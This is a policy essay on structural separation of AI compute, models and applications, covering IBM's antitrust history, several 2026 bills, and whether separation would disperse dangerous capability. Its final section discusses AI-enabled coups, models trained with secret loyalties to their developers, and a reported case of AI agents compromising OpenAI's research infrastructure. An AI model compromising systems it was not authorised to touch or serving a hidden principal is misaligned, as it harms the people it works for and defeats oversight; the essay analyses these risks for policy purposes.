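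These buyers switch providers unusually readily. Large companies with negotiated contracts do not appear in the data, and other evidence suggests that they switch less. According to BigDATAwire, a mid-2025 survey by Menlo Ventures found that only 11% of teams had changed provider in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider. Menlo also reported that OpenAI's share of business usage had halved in two years. Its share could fall this far with little switching because business spending on models had more than doubled in six months, and companies can give new work to another developer without moving their existing work.

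Many companies also use several developers at once. In the a16z survey, 78% used OpenAI's models in their products or operations and 44% used Anthropic's, so at least 22% used both. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found the same pattern among applications on OpenRouter, and found that some new models, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, added to total usage without obviously taking it from others. A company that already uses two developers is much less vulnerable to either of them.

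Price seems to matter less than quality, though estimates differ widely. *State of AI* (2026), which also uses OpenRouter data, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage, and concluded that leading developers keep their pricing power. But expensive models are usually better, which hides the effect of price. Zhang and colleagues adjust for capability and estimate about 7% more usage for the same price difference, which they think may still be too low. Some businesses are tempted by cheaper models. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes one chief executive who calls the risk of customers leaving for them "existential".

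The closest thing to the System/360 may be the developer's application. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that customers have built Claude Code so deeply into their software testing and compliance systems that they would keep it even if another developer had a better model. The report gives little evidence for this, but it is plausible. If it is right, applications tie customers to a developer in a way that its models do not. Separating ownership would not weaken that tie, because the coding tool would be just as hard to remove under a new owner. A rule that such tools must work with other developers' models would address it more directly.

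### Captured innovation

Showalter and Edelson draw another lesson from IBM that does not depend on how easily customers can leave. They argue that dominant technology companies do invent, but hold back inventions that threaten their existing business. When the companies finally release such an invention, they tie it to the old product. Showalter and Edelson call this captured innovation.

After the System/360, Thomas Watson Jr. said that IBM could not again make nearly all its leased machines obsolete at once. He set a policy of never announcing a new technology that would take up more than a quarter of production. A second example is AT&T, which launched a data network called Net 1000 in 1982. It cost several times as much as competing networks, lacked the simple connections that businesses wanted, and closed in 1986.

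Their third case is Google. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A transformer works out how the words in a passage relate to one another, and it can process them at the same time instead of one after another, so developers can spread training over many chips and use far more text. Google trained a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2020 but did not release it. Its leaders reportedly feared for the company's reputation, and a chatbot that answered questions directly might have hurt the search business. LaMDA's lead engineers left in 2021, and by 2023 everyone who wrote the transformer paper had left too.

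In late 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was built on the same design. Google's executives saw it as a threat to the company's existence, and Google released its own chatbot within four months. Google then added the technology to its photo service and search engine. Showalter and Edelson see this as the old habit of tying an invention to existing products.

The account describes Google's delay well but explains it less convincingly. A company determined to capture the transformer would be unlikely to publish it. These models often made things up, so a company without a monopoly could also have held back to protect its reputation. Google now sells other companies access to Gemini, so it has done more with the technology than improve its own products.

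If Showalter and Edelson are right about Google, the case for separation is weaker in one respect. A competitor, not a court or regulator, brought the transformer to the public, as they accept. This was possible because Google had no monopoly in large models. They recommend no particular remedy. Google was already a defendant in the search case, but they do not attribute its change of course to that case.

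OpenAI also relied on another giant, Microsoft, which reportedly spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a computing system to train OpenAI's models. Microsoft had little hope of beating Google in search, but language models gave it a market where it could compete. A ban on cloud companies owning stakes in model developers would have made the partnership much harder. OpenAI could still have rented machines, but it had little revenue to pay for them.

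Captured innovation is a better argument for a different split, between a laboratory and the product its inventions threaten. A laboratory independent of Google's search business would have had no advertising income to protect and might have sold a chatbot sooner. But it would also have had no search profits to pay for its research, and Showalter and Edelson themselves count such funding among a monopolist's advantages.

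### Speed and copying

A lawsuit about a particular AI model would outlast the model. Zhang and colleagues find that developers stop offering a version after a median of sixteen months. A developer's advantage carries over between versions and so lasts longer, but they estimate that a lead over the other top developers still shrinks by 40% to 50% a year. The search case against Google took five years from complaint to final judgment. Over five years at those rates, a lead would shrink to less than a tenth of its original size unless the developer renewed it.

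The ranking of the leading companies changes quickly, but the same three stayed in front throughout 2025 and 2026. If the concern is how few companies lead, fast releases are a weak argument for doing nothing and a better one for preferring rules that apply in advance over remedies that follow a trial.

Weights also differ from mainframes in that they can be copied, so when a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can run it and sell access. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compared such hosts and found almost no relation between price and accuracy, though the more expensive hosts answered faster. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that the service can also vary with the task and the time. For open models, developing and hosting are already separate businesses, without any law requiring it.

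An application company can turn to open models if the leading developers refuse to supply it. Brookings reports that start-ups welcome cheap Chinese open models, while in-house programmers at large companies rarely use them. Open models are only a partial substitute when a product needs the strongest model.

### What IBM's history can and cannot tell us about AI

IBM's history supports these inferences:

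- A supplier that fears a lawsuit may change its terms before any court rules, but it will probably keep the ones that protect its main business. IBM put prices on its application programs and went on giving away its operating systems.
- Independent firms lose sales when a supplier includes a competing application in the price of something customers already buy. A separate price can help them, provided many customers have similar needs.
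- Opening one layer can move market power to another. After the IBM personal computer it went to Microsoft and Intel, and in AI it could go to Nvidia or to the owner of an application that customers cannot easily replace.

It does not support these:

- That a ban on owning compute, models and applications together would increase innovation. IBM kept its main businesses together, and the break-up of AT&T is better evidence on this point.
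- That AI needs unbundling before independent application companies can exist.
- That a dominant company's inventions stay out of reach until the government acts.
- That a long lawsuit would have the effect on AI developers that it may have had on IBM, whose hold on mainframes lasted long enough for years of caution to matter.
- That separation would change who can direct the most powerful AI systems. IBM's customers already ran the machines themselves, and unbundling changed what they paid for.

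## Proposals to separate computing, models and applications

No American law requires companies to separate AI computing, models and applications. Politicians and policy researchers proposed several such laws in 2025 and 2026, but the proposals differ on which businesses must be separated. Meta could keep all its businesses under one proposal but would have to choose between its AI models and Facebook under another.

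### Computing from models

The most fully drafted plan is Ramzanali's sample bill, which would separate companies that rent out computing from companies that make or sell AI. It covers any company that rents out machines and storage (infrastructure as a service) or offers ready-made tools on which customers build and run their own programs (platform as a service). Starting twelve months after enactment, such a company could not own a business that deals in AI models, AI applications or software as a service (finished programs that people use over the internet). Ramzanali keeps infrastructure and platform products together because separating them is not feasible today.

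The ban also applies to whoever owns the cloud business, so Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have to split. Ramzanali expects each parent to sell its shares in the cloud business. Amazon would keep Nova, Alexa and its online shop, while Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, would become an independent company with no directors, staff or contractors in common with Amazon. AWS could use AI to improve its own operations but could not offer that AI to customers. It could probably keep designing Trainium chips, because the ban does not mention chips. Ramzanali lists chip design among the cloud companies' conflicts of interest, so the ban would leave that conflict in place.

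Twelve months is a tight deadline, given that AT&T took two years to divide itself after agreeing to do so. Anyone harmed by a violation could sue for three times their losses, which would give the companies a strong reason to hurry.

Ramzanali argues that shareholders might gain from a split. Investors often value a group of unrelated businesses at less than the sum of its parts, and some customers hesitate to buy cloud services from a company that competes with them. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google could have split voluntarily at any time, and none of them has. Their managers apparently think the businesses are worth more together, or prefer to run large companies.

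Ramzanali and Rajan cite some evidence of the harm this split is meant to prevent. In a January 2025 report, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that a large cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for scarce chips in order to serve a model developer that was its partner. This is stronger evidence than the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus because it describes something that happened. But the developer was a partner, not a subsidiary, so a rule that covered only full ownership would not have prevented this harm.

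### Computing that a company builds for itself

Ramzanali's bill exempts private clouds, meaning computing that a company builds for its own use. Companies of every size still run their own machines, so a rule covering them would be hard to administer, and Ramzanali does not think such machines distort any market. He concedes that the exemption leaves some vertical integration in place, such as Meta's data centres.

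The exemption could also cover companies that the bill is supposed to split. Google could sell the business that rents machines to outsiders and keep the data centres and TPU chips that it uses for Gemini. It would still own chips, computing, a leading model and applications, but it would no longer be a cloud provider under the bill. The effect would depend on how Google divided its machines between itself and the new company. That division would matter a great deal to Anthropic, which has committed to buying Google's computing until 2033.

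The exemption would also give a model developer a reason not to rent out spare machines. SpaceX trains Grok in its own data centres and sells some of its computing capacity to other companies. The bill would require it to give up one of these businesses, and turning away outside customers would be much easier than selling Grok. Developers that own no data centres would then have one fewer supplier.

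A size threshold could distinguish Meta from a hospital with a server room, but Ramzanali's bill does not include one. The paper rejects a minimum size for cloud providers on the grounds that small businesses play no meaningful part in the cloud market and newcomers should meet the same standard. That argument does not apply to private computing, where small owners are common and a few very large ones matter most.

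### Jayapal's charter for AI companies

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat whose Seattle district includes Amazon's headquarters, published a broader plan on 1 October 2026. Under the National AI Charter Act, every AI company would need a federal charter, as a national bank does, and could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both. The plan is a framework that has not yet been introduced as a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). When asked on 1 December, Jayapal said AWS would have to choose between its cloud infrastructure and its AI systems and sell the other, according to *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026).

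The framework would also bar a chartered AI company from taking part in search or social media, and from owning businesses in sectors such as retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. The aim, according to *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2026), is that "AI isn't baked into the core Internet platforms everyone uses". Google could therefore not keep Gemini and its search engine in one company, whatever it did with its data centres. This would partly address the problem of companies using profits from old businesses to fund new ones, which a split between cloud and models would not solve.

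Jayapal would also ban shared executive boards, exclusive bundles and cross-equity stakes. Amazon and Google would presumably have to sell their shares in Anthropic, and Nvidia would have to sell its shares in several developers. Ramzanali's bill might cover Amazon's stake through its definition of a "beneficial interest", but making chips would not be enough for the bill to cover Nvidia's stakes.

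Broadband Breakfast points out that the framework doesn't define "AI company" or explain how the rules would apply to particular corporate structures. If adapting an open model to detect fraud made a bank an AI company, the bank would have to give up either the fraud detector or banking. If only companies that sell models counted as AI companies, Meta might argue that it isn't one because it gives Llama away. An undefined phrase in the Glass-Steagall Act eventually let banking groups back into the securities business.

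This is Jayapal's second attempt at structural separation. In 2021 she introduced the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, which would have barred the largest online platforms from owning businesses that gave them a conflict of interest. The House Judiciary Committee approved it, but Congress never passed it. Ramzanali modelled the cloud ban on that bill.

### Models from applications

Few people have asked Congress to separate model developers from applications. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists the idea among several possible separations, along with keeping chip designers from investing in AI developers, but does not draft a rule. A full separation would make OpenAI choose between its GPT models and ChatGPT. Anthropic would have to choose between its models and its applications, Claude Code and the Claude app. Google would have to divest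 either Gemini or Gmail, Maps and YouTube.

The line between models and applications would be hard to draw because OpenAI could move many of ChatGPT's features into the model or the API. If an API can search the web, remember past conversations and carry out long tasks, a customer needs only a simple interface to turn it into a chatbot. A legislature would have to decide which of those features belonged to the model and update the decision every few months.

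Ramzanali wants a complete split between cloud companies and models, but Ramzanali and Rajan propose only a neutrality rule between models and applications. Their sample law would forbid a model developer from discriminating unjustly or unreasonably among "similarly situated" customers in price, access, speed, usage limits, reliability and the versions they can use. Customers would include the developer's own applications and companies it has invested in. OpenAI's start-up fund, for example, has invested in Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers and uses OpenAI's models among others.

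The sample law would also ban a developer from giving its affiliates priority when capacity is scarce, charging customers for switching to another model, or using private information from a customer's application to compete with it. The developer would have to publish its prices and its reasons for refusing service. It could still sell faster or better service at a higher price, and refuse customers that are under sanctions or involved in fraud or other illegal activity.

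Ramzanali and Rajan say the rule would have prevented Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice in 2025, and a spokesperson said it was saving capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Under the sample law, a shortage of capacity would be a poor excuse for favouring partners. Anthropic could still argue that a customer about to join its main competitor was not "similarly situated" to other customers. The sample law does not define that term, so a court would have to settle the point, too late to help Windsurf.

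Ramzanali and former FCC chairman Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, explain why they would require neutrality but not separation. They accept developers building applications but object to them using control of a model to hold back competing applications. They compare models to the railways and telephone networks that American law required to serve customers without discrimination.

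Separate ownership would solve a problem that a neutrality rule handles poorly. Suppose a developer sells its own coding tool for $200 a month, and a heavy user's requests would cost an outside company $300 at the published API price. If running the model costs the developer $100, it earns $100 on that user. An independent tool that also charged $200 would lose $100, even though it got the same speed and price as every other outside customer.

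The sample law counts the developer's own tool as a customer, so in principle the tool should pay the same $300. But no money changes hands inside a company, so officials would have to work out what price to count the tool as paying. The FCC faced a similar problem when it used special accounts to stop telephone companies from subsidising their computing services. If another company owned the coding tool, that company would have to pay the developer a real price.

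However, a flat $200 subscription is a good deal for heavy users. A separation that ended it might help independent tools but make coding tools more expensive.

Congress or individual states could adopt a neutrality rule. California passed a neutrality law for internet providers in 2018, and a federal appeals court refused to block it in 2022. Ramzanali and Rajan think the FTC could also write such a rule, but expect lawsuits if it tried. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act already bars the largest online platforms from favouring their own products or discriminating among business users. Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission recently decided not to extend the Act to generative AI.

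### Weights from their developer

A third form of separation would split the company that trains a model from the company that holds the weights and sells access to it. Nobody appears to have proposed requiring this, but some of the necessary arrangements already exist by contract. When customers buy Claude through Amazon's cloud, the model runs on Amazon's machines, so they must hold a copy of the weights. Anthropic still decides which models Amazon may offer and on what terms.

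A company can sell access to a model without holding its weights. In August 2025 Oracle agreed to offer Google's Gemini models to its cloud customers, according to Barnett's *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026). Such a reseller can run its own copy of the model or pass each request to the developer's machines. If it passes requests on, the developer can still cut off the service at any time.

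Under a compulsory version, the developer would train a model and license it to one or more hosts, but would have to stop selling access itself. The hosts would run the model, deal with customers and pay the developer a royalty. A host with no application of its own would have had no reason to cut off Windsurf. But the developer has to run the model to test it and usually builds later versions from earlier ones, so the law could hardly stop it from keeping a copy.

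Licensing would not remove the developer's market power either. If customers badly wanted one model, its developer could charge a high royalty, which hosts would pass on to them. With only one or two hosts, each might also add a markup. More hosts would reduce that markup but create more copies of the weights that could be stolen. When the government made Bell license its patents in 1956, the inventions were already public, so Bell lost only its power to charge for them. By contrast, a developer that hands over weights cannot be sure of getting every copy back.

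Open weights take this separation furthest, but the developer may still keep some control through the licence. Ramzanali and Rajan argue that a developer could use licence terms to discriminate among customers, and they would apply their neutrality rule to open models whose developers keep that ability.

Ramzanali's cloud bill would stop Amazon from selling Claude, but an independent company could still rent Amazon's machines, license Claude and sell access to it. The bill might therefore create a market for independent hosting of closed models, but only if developers chose to license their models.

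### AI from everything else

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a different kind of separation in June 2026. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) would tax large AI companies in newly issued shares, giving a public fund half of each company. It would also require companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue to move their AI business into a separate company within 90 days of enactment. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the split ensures that the public's stake is in the AI business. Without it, the tax on Amazon, for example, would also give the fund half of the company's online retail business.

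The bill puts AI data centres, AI chips, advanced robotics and large AI models into a single category of AI business. A model counts as large if training it took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company could own chips, data centres and models together if it had no other business. Google would have to move its TPUs, AI data centres and Gemini out of the company that runs its search engine, but the three could stay together. The bill would not address the conflicts of interest that concern Ramzanali, since AWS and Nova would still have the same owner.

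It would also divide the cloud business. A data centre counts as AI if companies use it to develop or run AI models at scale, or if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either very high-powered server racks or liquid cooling. Amazon would have to put these data centres in the AI company and leave ordinary ones, which serve many of the same customers, with the retail business.

The table applies the wording of the three proposals to the companies as they stood in early December 2026. The entries for Jayapal's framework are the least certain because they depend heavily on what counts as an AI company.

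| Company | Ramzanali's cloud bill | Jayapal's framework | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Cloud, or Nova and Alexa | Cloud or Nova; sell stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI | AI business apart from the shop |
| Google | Cloud, or Gemini and search | Data centres or Gemini; Gemini or search; sell stake in Anthropic | AI business apart from search |
| Microsoft | Cloud, or its models, Copilot and Office | Cloud or its models; sell stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic | AI business apart from Windows and Office |
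| Meta | No change | Llama or its social networks | Llama and AI data centres apart from its social networks |
| SpaceX with xAI | Renting out computing, or Grok | Data centres or Grok; Grok or X | AI business apart from rockets and X |
| Nvidia | No change unless it rents out computing | Sell stakes in developers; probably also its open models | AI chips apart from PC graphics chips |

The bill would bar an AI company from being "held by any entity engaged in any business other than" AI, but it does not define "held". Read literally, the ban would stop pension funds and insurers from owning shares in Anthropic.

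The wealth fund could also weaken competition among the companies it partly owned. A shareholder with half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic gains little when one cuts its price to take a customer from the other. The bill bars the commission that would run the fund from using its votes to coordinate competitors. That would prevent an agreement, but managers would still know that their largest shareholder also held a half stake in their competitors.

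### Stopping integration before it happens

Governments can also challenge a purchase under the Clayton Act to prevent companies from combining. The Department of Justice is looking into Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face, the site for sharing open models.

Nvidia does not need Hugging Face to sell chips, so the main concern is that it could use the company to put other chip designers at a disadvantage. Developers who download a model also need software that runs it well on their machines. If Hugging Face made its software work better on Nvidia's chips, or released improvements for them first, customers would have another reason to avoid Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium. Nvidia might also learn from download records which models were becoming popular on competing chips. Amazon already shares revenue with Hugging Face, according to Ramzanali, so it would be in business with a competitor.

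Preventing the purchase would be much easier than undoing it later, but the government would still have to prove its case. Barnett notes that a court in 2019 required the government to show, with facts specific to the deal, that a merger between a supplier and its customer was likely to harm competition. The government lost that case, over AT&T's purchase of the media company Time Warner. A settlement with conditions may be more likely, like the one reached when IBM bought ROLM in 1984. Here the condition might be a duty to support competing chips equally, which is a neutrality rule for one company.

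Merger review does not affect businesses that a company builds itself, such as Claude Code or Gemini, and it may not stop a company from acquiring much of a competitor without buying it. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most senior staff of Inflection AI and licensed its technology. In 2025 Google paid $2.4 billion for a similar arrangement with Windsurf after OpenAI's planned purchase fell through. British, German and European Union regulators looked into the Inflection deal, but none took action against it.

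In May 2026 Ramzanali and Wheeler warned that SpaceX was likely to buy Cursor, then the leading independent coding tool, which let users choose among many developers' models. SpaceX has since bought Cursor and renamed it Grok Build, according to DevOps.com's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build* (2026). A neutrality rule for models would require SpaceX to offer Grok to other coding tools on equal terms, but it would not require SpaceX's own tool to keep offering Claude.

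### The case against intervention

Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, makes the fullest case against intervention. Barnett's article covers events through December 2025 and discusses regulators' investigations of partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, not the separation bills. Most of its arguments apply even more strongly to separation, which would forbid what the regulators were only investigating.

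Its main argument is that the partnerships divide work efficiently. Cloud companies are good at raising money and building data centres, while small companies are often better at inventing. OpenAI needed billions of dollars before it had a profitable business, and Barnett doubts that venture capital firms would have risked that much. Without Microsoft, OpenAI might have remained a little-known start-up. Even DeepSeek, known for its low training costs, spent a total of about $500 million on development and infrastructure, by one estimate.

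Barnett also argues that the partnerships do not lock anyone in. Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's only cloud supplier in January 2025 and its right of first refusal in October 2025. By then OpenAI had signed a computing contract worth $11.9 billion with CoreWeave and had made deals with Oracle and Google. It had also licensed its chatbot to Apple and was selling its own products to businesses for less than Microsoft charged. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI's competitors, including Mistral and Inflection. Barnett sees this as Microsoft diversifying because it does not know which part of the industry will make money.

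Barnett argues that anyone who objects to such partnerships should show how else an independent developer could have entered the market as quickly, not just compare the partnerships with an ideal arrangement. Barnett also argues that if regulators block them, the cloud companies will build models themselves and new developers will struggle to pay for computing.

This is a serious objection to Ramzanali's and Jayapal's plans, and the exemption for private computing makes it stronger. A ban on investment by cloud companies would remove one source of money for developers without data centres, while Meta could keep spending its advertising profits on models. Google could do the same if it sold its cloud business. The market would probably be left to a few companies rich enough to own their computing, models and applications.

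The argument about money is weaker for the leading developers than it was in 2019. Other investors provided more than three quarters of the money Anthropic raised in May 2026. A ban would hurt a new developer much more than Anthropic or OpenAI. It would therefore be a poor way to increase the number of developers, but it would not eliminate the existing ones.

The evidence on exclusivity is also mixed. OpenAI depended on Microsoft alone for more than five years, and the terms loosened only after ChatGPT had made OpenAI powerful enough to negotiate. A new developer would have less bargaining power. The FTC's finding about scarce chips shows that a cloud company can favour a partner without any exclusive contract.

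Barnett accepts that a company can harm competition by shutting out equally efficient rivals, as Microsoft did to Netscape, but thinks this is unlikely in AI because other large companies can offer similar bundles. Google can put its models into its office programs just as Microsoft can. This answers the concern for customers choosing between Google and Microsoft, but not for a start-up with one application and no office programs. Barnett and the American courts do not count harm to such a start-up as harm to competition, but Congress could still decide that it wants many independent application companies, even if customers would have done well without them.

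To show that AI markets are competitive, Barnett counts 648 AI firms in which thirteen large technology companies invested between July 2019 and December 2025. The total includes a firm once for each investor, so the model developer AI21 appears five times. Barnett also cites Nokia, whose operating system fell from 37% of the smartphone market in early 2009 to 4% in early 2014, after Google gave Android away to phone makers. An open model could take market share from a closed one in the same way. Market leadership can change quickly, but in Nokia's case it passed to Google, which later lost a monopoly case over search defaults on phones.

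Barnett's objections are weakest against a neutrality rule for models, which would leave every investment and partnership in place. They are stronger against the neutrality section of Ramzanali's cloud bill, which bans the discounts and priority that are much of what a developer gains from a partnership. That section could discourage partnerships even if nobody had to sell shares.

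## Whether separation would disperse dangerous capability

Barnett and the supporters of separation disagree mostly about competition issues, such as who can enter the market, what customers pay and who gets scarce chips. Even if the supporters are right about all of these, a ban on common ownership might do little to stop a few people from controlling the most dangerous AI systems.

### Sales and capability

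A laboratory with 300 staff could train the strongest model in the world and sell nothing. Its staff could use the model to find flaws in other people's software and to design its successor. Another company could sell a cheap, weak model for writing product descriptions and have 80% of its market, with two competitors at 10% each.

Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares, which has a maximum of 10,000. With shares of 80, 10 and 10 percent, the index here is 6,600. The laboratory adds nothing to it, and wouldn't even if its model became ten times more capable. A competition authority would investigate the seller of product descriptions, even though someone worried about capability concentration would start with the laboratory.

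All the leading developers sell something, but some of their strongest models are not for sale. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5, its top model at the time. Staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, and Anthropic had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported from more than two dozen sources that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An unreleased research version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem open for more than 150 years.

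Figures for model sales leave out these systems and most of what Anthropic does with its compute. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to serving customers and most of the rest to research, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

### The argument in four steps

The claim that separation would disperse dangerous capability needs four premises:

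1. The danger lies in one actor controlling a frontier model, the compute to run it at scale, and its uses.
2. Separation puts these under different owners.
3. Contracts and shareholdings do not rebuild the joint control.
4. The separate owners would check one another.

The argument holds only if all of them are true. If contracts restore joint control, for example, it doesn't matter how well separate owners might have checked one another.

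### Why joint control is dangerous

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, gives the best reasons to fear joint control. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and people who refuse illegal orders have been an important check on power. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions that could keep other forces from intervening. Forethought argues that someone with exclusive access to AI that outperformed human experts at weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy could do without most human supporters.

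Such a person would need the model and a lot of compute. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was using more than one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. If one copy of a model runs on eight chips, a million chips could run 125,000 copies. A thief with stolen weights and 80 chips would have the same model but could run only ten copies, a far smaller workforce.

Control over how a model is used matters because the public version refuses some requests. Forethought notes that developers' own staff often have versions with few such safeguards, and that a chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored access.

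However, AI can be dangerous without anyone having all of this. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that people can train the safeguards out of a model once its weights are public, and that attackers have misused closed models through ordinary commercial accounts. AI can also do harm that nobody intended. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company discovered in July that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used to train models.

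Joint control is therefore the main danger if the worry is a seizure of power, but not if it is a cyberattack by a small group. Dispersal reduces the risk of a seizure of power but can increase the risk of attacks by small groups. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentration nor diffusion is automatically safe, and that anyone predicting catastrophe from concentration must explain why the means of correcting it would fail. Forethought would prefer public access to general intellectual and strategic abilities, but where that is too risky, it would accept wide access among a developer's staff, its auditors and the different branches of government.

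### What a split would divide

Google, which is active in every layer of the stack, is the best example of the joint control that separation is supposed to end. Its managers can give Gemini more compute without asking anyone outside the company. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how this kind of advantage grows as more compute produces better models, which attract customers, whose payments buy more compute. A ban on owning both clouds and models would stop Google from completing this cycle inside one company.

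OpenAI and Anthropic, however, are already largely separate from the companies that own their compute. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Yet these are the two companies that Mills says have models far stronger than anything they sell. Separate ownership has not prevented capability from concentrating in them, and it is hard to see why separating Google would work better.

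A developer could also build its own data centres. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic intends to do so, and the company had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Ramzanali's bill exempts computing that a company builds for its own use, so Anthropic could own its model and all the compute it needed, provided it rented none of that compute to outsiders. Jayapal's framework might not allow this. Developers would then have to rent all their compute, and whether separation had any effect would depend on the terms of their contracts.

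Separating models from applications would do even less to divide control over how models are used, because anyone with a model's weights and enough compute can use it without an application. A developer that could not sell a coding tool could still run 100,000 copies of its model on its own projects.

### The same index with different owners

Suppose four equal companies each own a cloud business and a frontier model, and nobody else is in either market. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 4 × 25², or 2,500, in each market. If a law then makes all four spin off their clouds, there are four cloud companies and four model developers, and the index is still 2,500 in each market. It doesn't reflect the fact that no company owns both a cloud and a model anymore.

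If the developers now rent computing power by the month from whichever cloud company is cheapest, each of them needs a supplier's consent to run its model. But a cloud company that distrusted a developer could not stop it alone, because the developer would go to another supplier. Every cloud company with spare capacity would have to refuse. Advocates of separation want more competition between cloud companies, but that competition makes each company's refusal less effective.

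Suppose each developer signs a ten-year exclusive contract with one cloud company. The cloud company promises all its capacity to the developer, and the developer promises to buy nowhere else.

| | Common ownership | Separate, monthly rental | Separate, ten-year exclusive contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index for cloud computing | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Index for models | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
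| Companies that own a cloud and a frontier model | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Developers sure of a quarter of all compute for ten years | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Outside suppliers that would have to refuse in order to stop one developer | None could | Up to 4 | 1, if its contract allows |
| Compute that a fifth developer could rent | Whatever the four choose to sell | Whatever any cloud will sell | None |

The exclusive contracts restore most of what common ownership gave the developers. Four management teams again each have a frontier model and a quarter of the world's compute, which leaves none for a newcomer.

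The cloud company's managers still do not take orders from the developer, and either side can leave after ten years. The cloud company also becomes the only supplier that could stop the developer by refusing service, but this power is useful only if the contract lets the company use it. If the contract allows it to cut off a customer only for failing to pay or for breaking the law, it must keep serving a developer that is doing something dangerous but legal.

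### What contracts and shares give to whom

Real contracts are long but less exclusive. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft between November 2026 and June 2033, in addition to the minimums it has promised Google and Amazon. Sean puts Anthropic's commitments to all its suppliers at $895.4 billion, more than earlier estimates. Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, a competitor, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, under a contract that either side can cancel, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

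The minimums average about $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft over their terms. The SpaceX contract is worth $15 billion a year. Google, the largest of the four, therefore supplies about a third of the total. Anthropic would lose a lot of capacity if Google stopped serving it, but could keep running its models. Anthropic is in a stronger position than a developer in the exclusive case because it has long-term control of the compute and does not depend on any one supplier's consent.

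Shareholdings have restored less joint control, because Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic generally elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Amazon and Google cannot force Anthropic to hand over a model or use it in a particular way.

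Google's and Amazon's investments may still influence both them and Anthropic. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo, which gives Anthropic a reason to put sales first. Amazon's holding was worth about $74 billion on paper in spring 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, so Amazon would damage its own investment if it cut Anthropic off. Selling the shares would remove that reason to be lenient with Anthropic, which is probably the most useful thing separation could do about capability concentration. It would not make the supplier willing to act, because the supplier would still want Anthropic's payments for compute.

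### Whether the owners would check one another

A supplier can switch off its machines, a more direct power than most regulators have. Windsurf, for example, lost a supplier at five days' notice. Forethought also relies on the idea that powerful actors can restrain one another. It argues that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had access to the most powerful AI.

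But Forethought is describing actors with comparable AI, and separation between layers doesn't create such actors. It would take models away from the companies best placed to have them. Google can use Gemini today to look for attacks on its systems by another developer's AI. A cloud company that had to give up its model would have to buy AI from a developer, perhaps the one it was supposed to check. The secret loyalties Forethought worries about would make this worse. A developer's leaders might train a model to serve them while appearing to serve its buyer, and a buyer with weaker AI would have little chance of finding out.

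A supplier would also struggle to know when to act. It can see how many chips a customer is using, but it can't infer much from that about what the customer is doing with them. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, a model it had not yet released, because of evidence that the model had critical hacking abilities. According to figures OpenAI published, the compute for training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the next week, but other models took up about 85% of what this freed. A supplier that saw only total use would have noticed almost no change.

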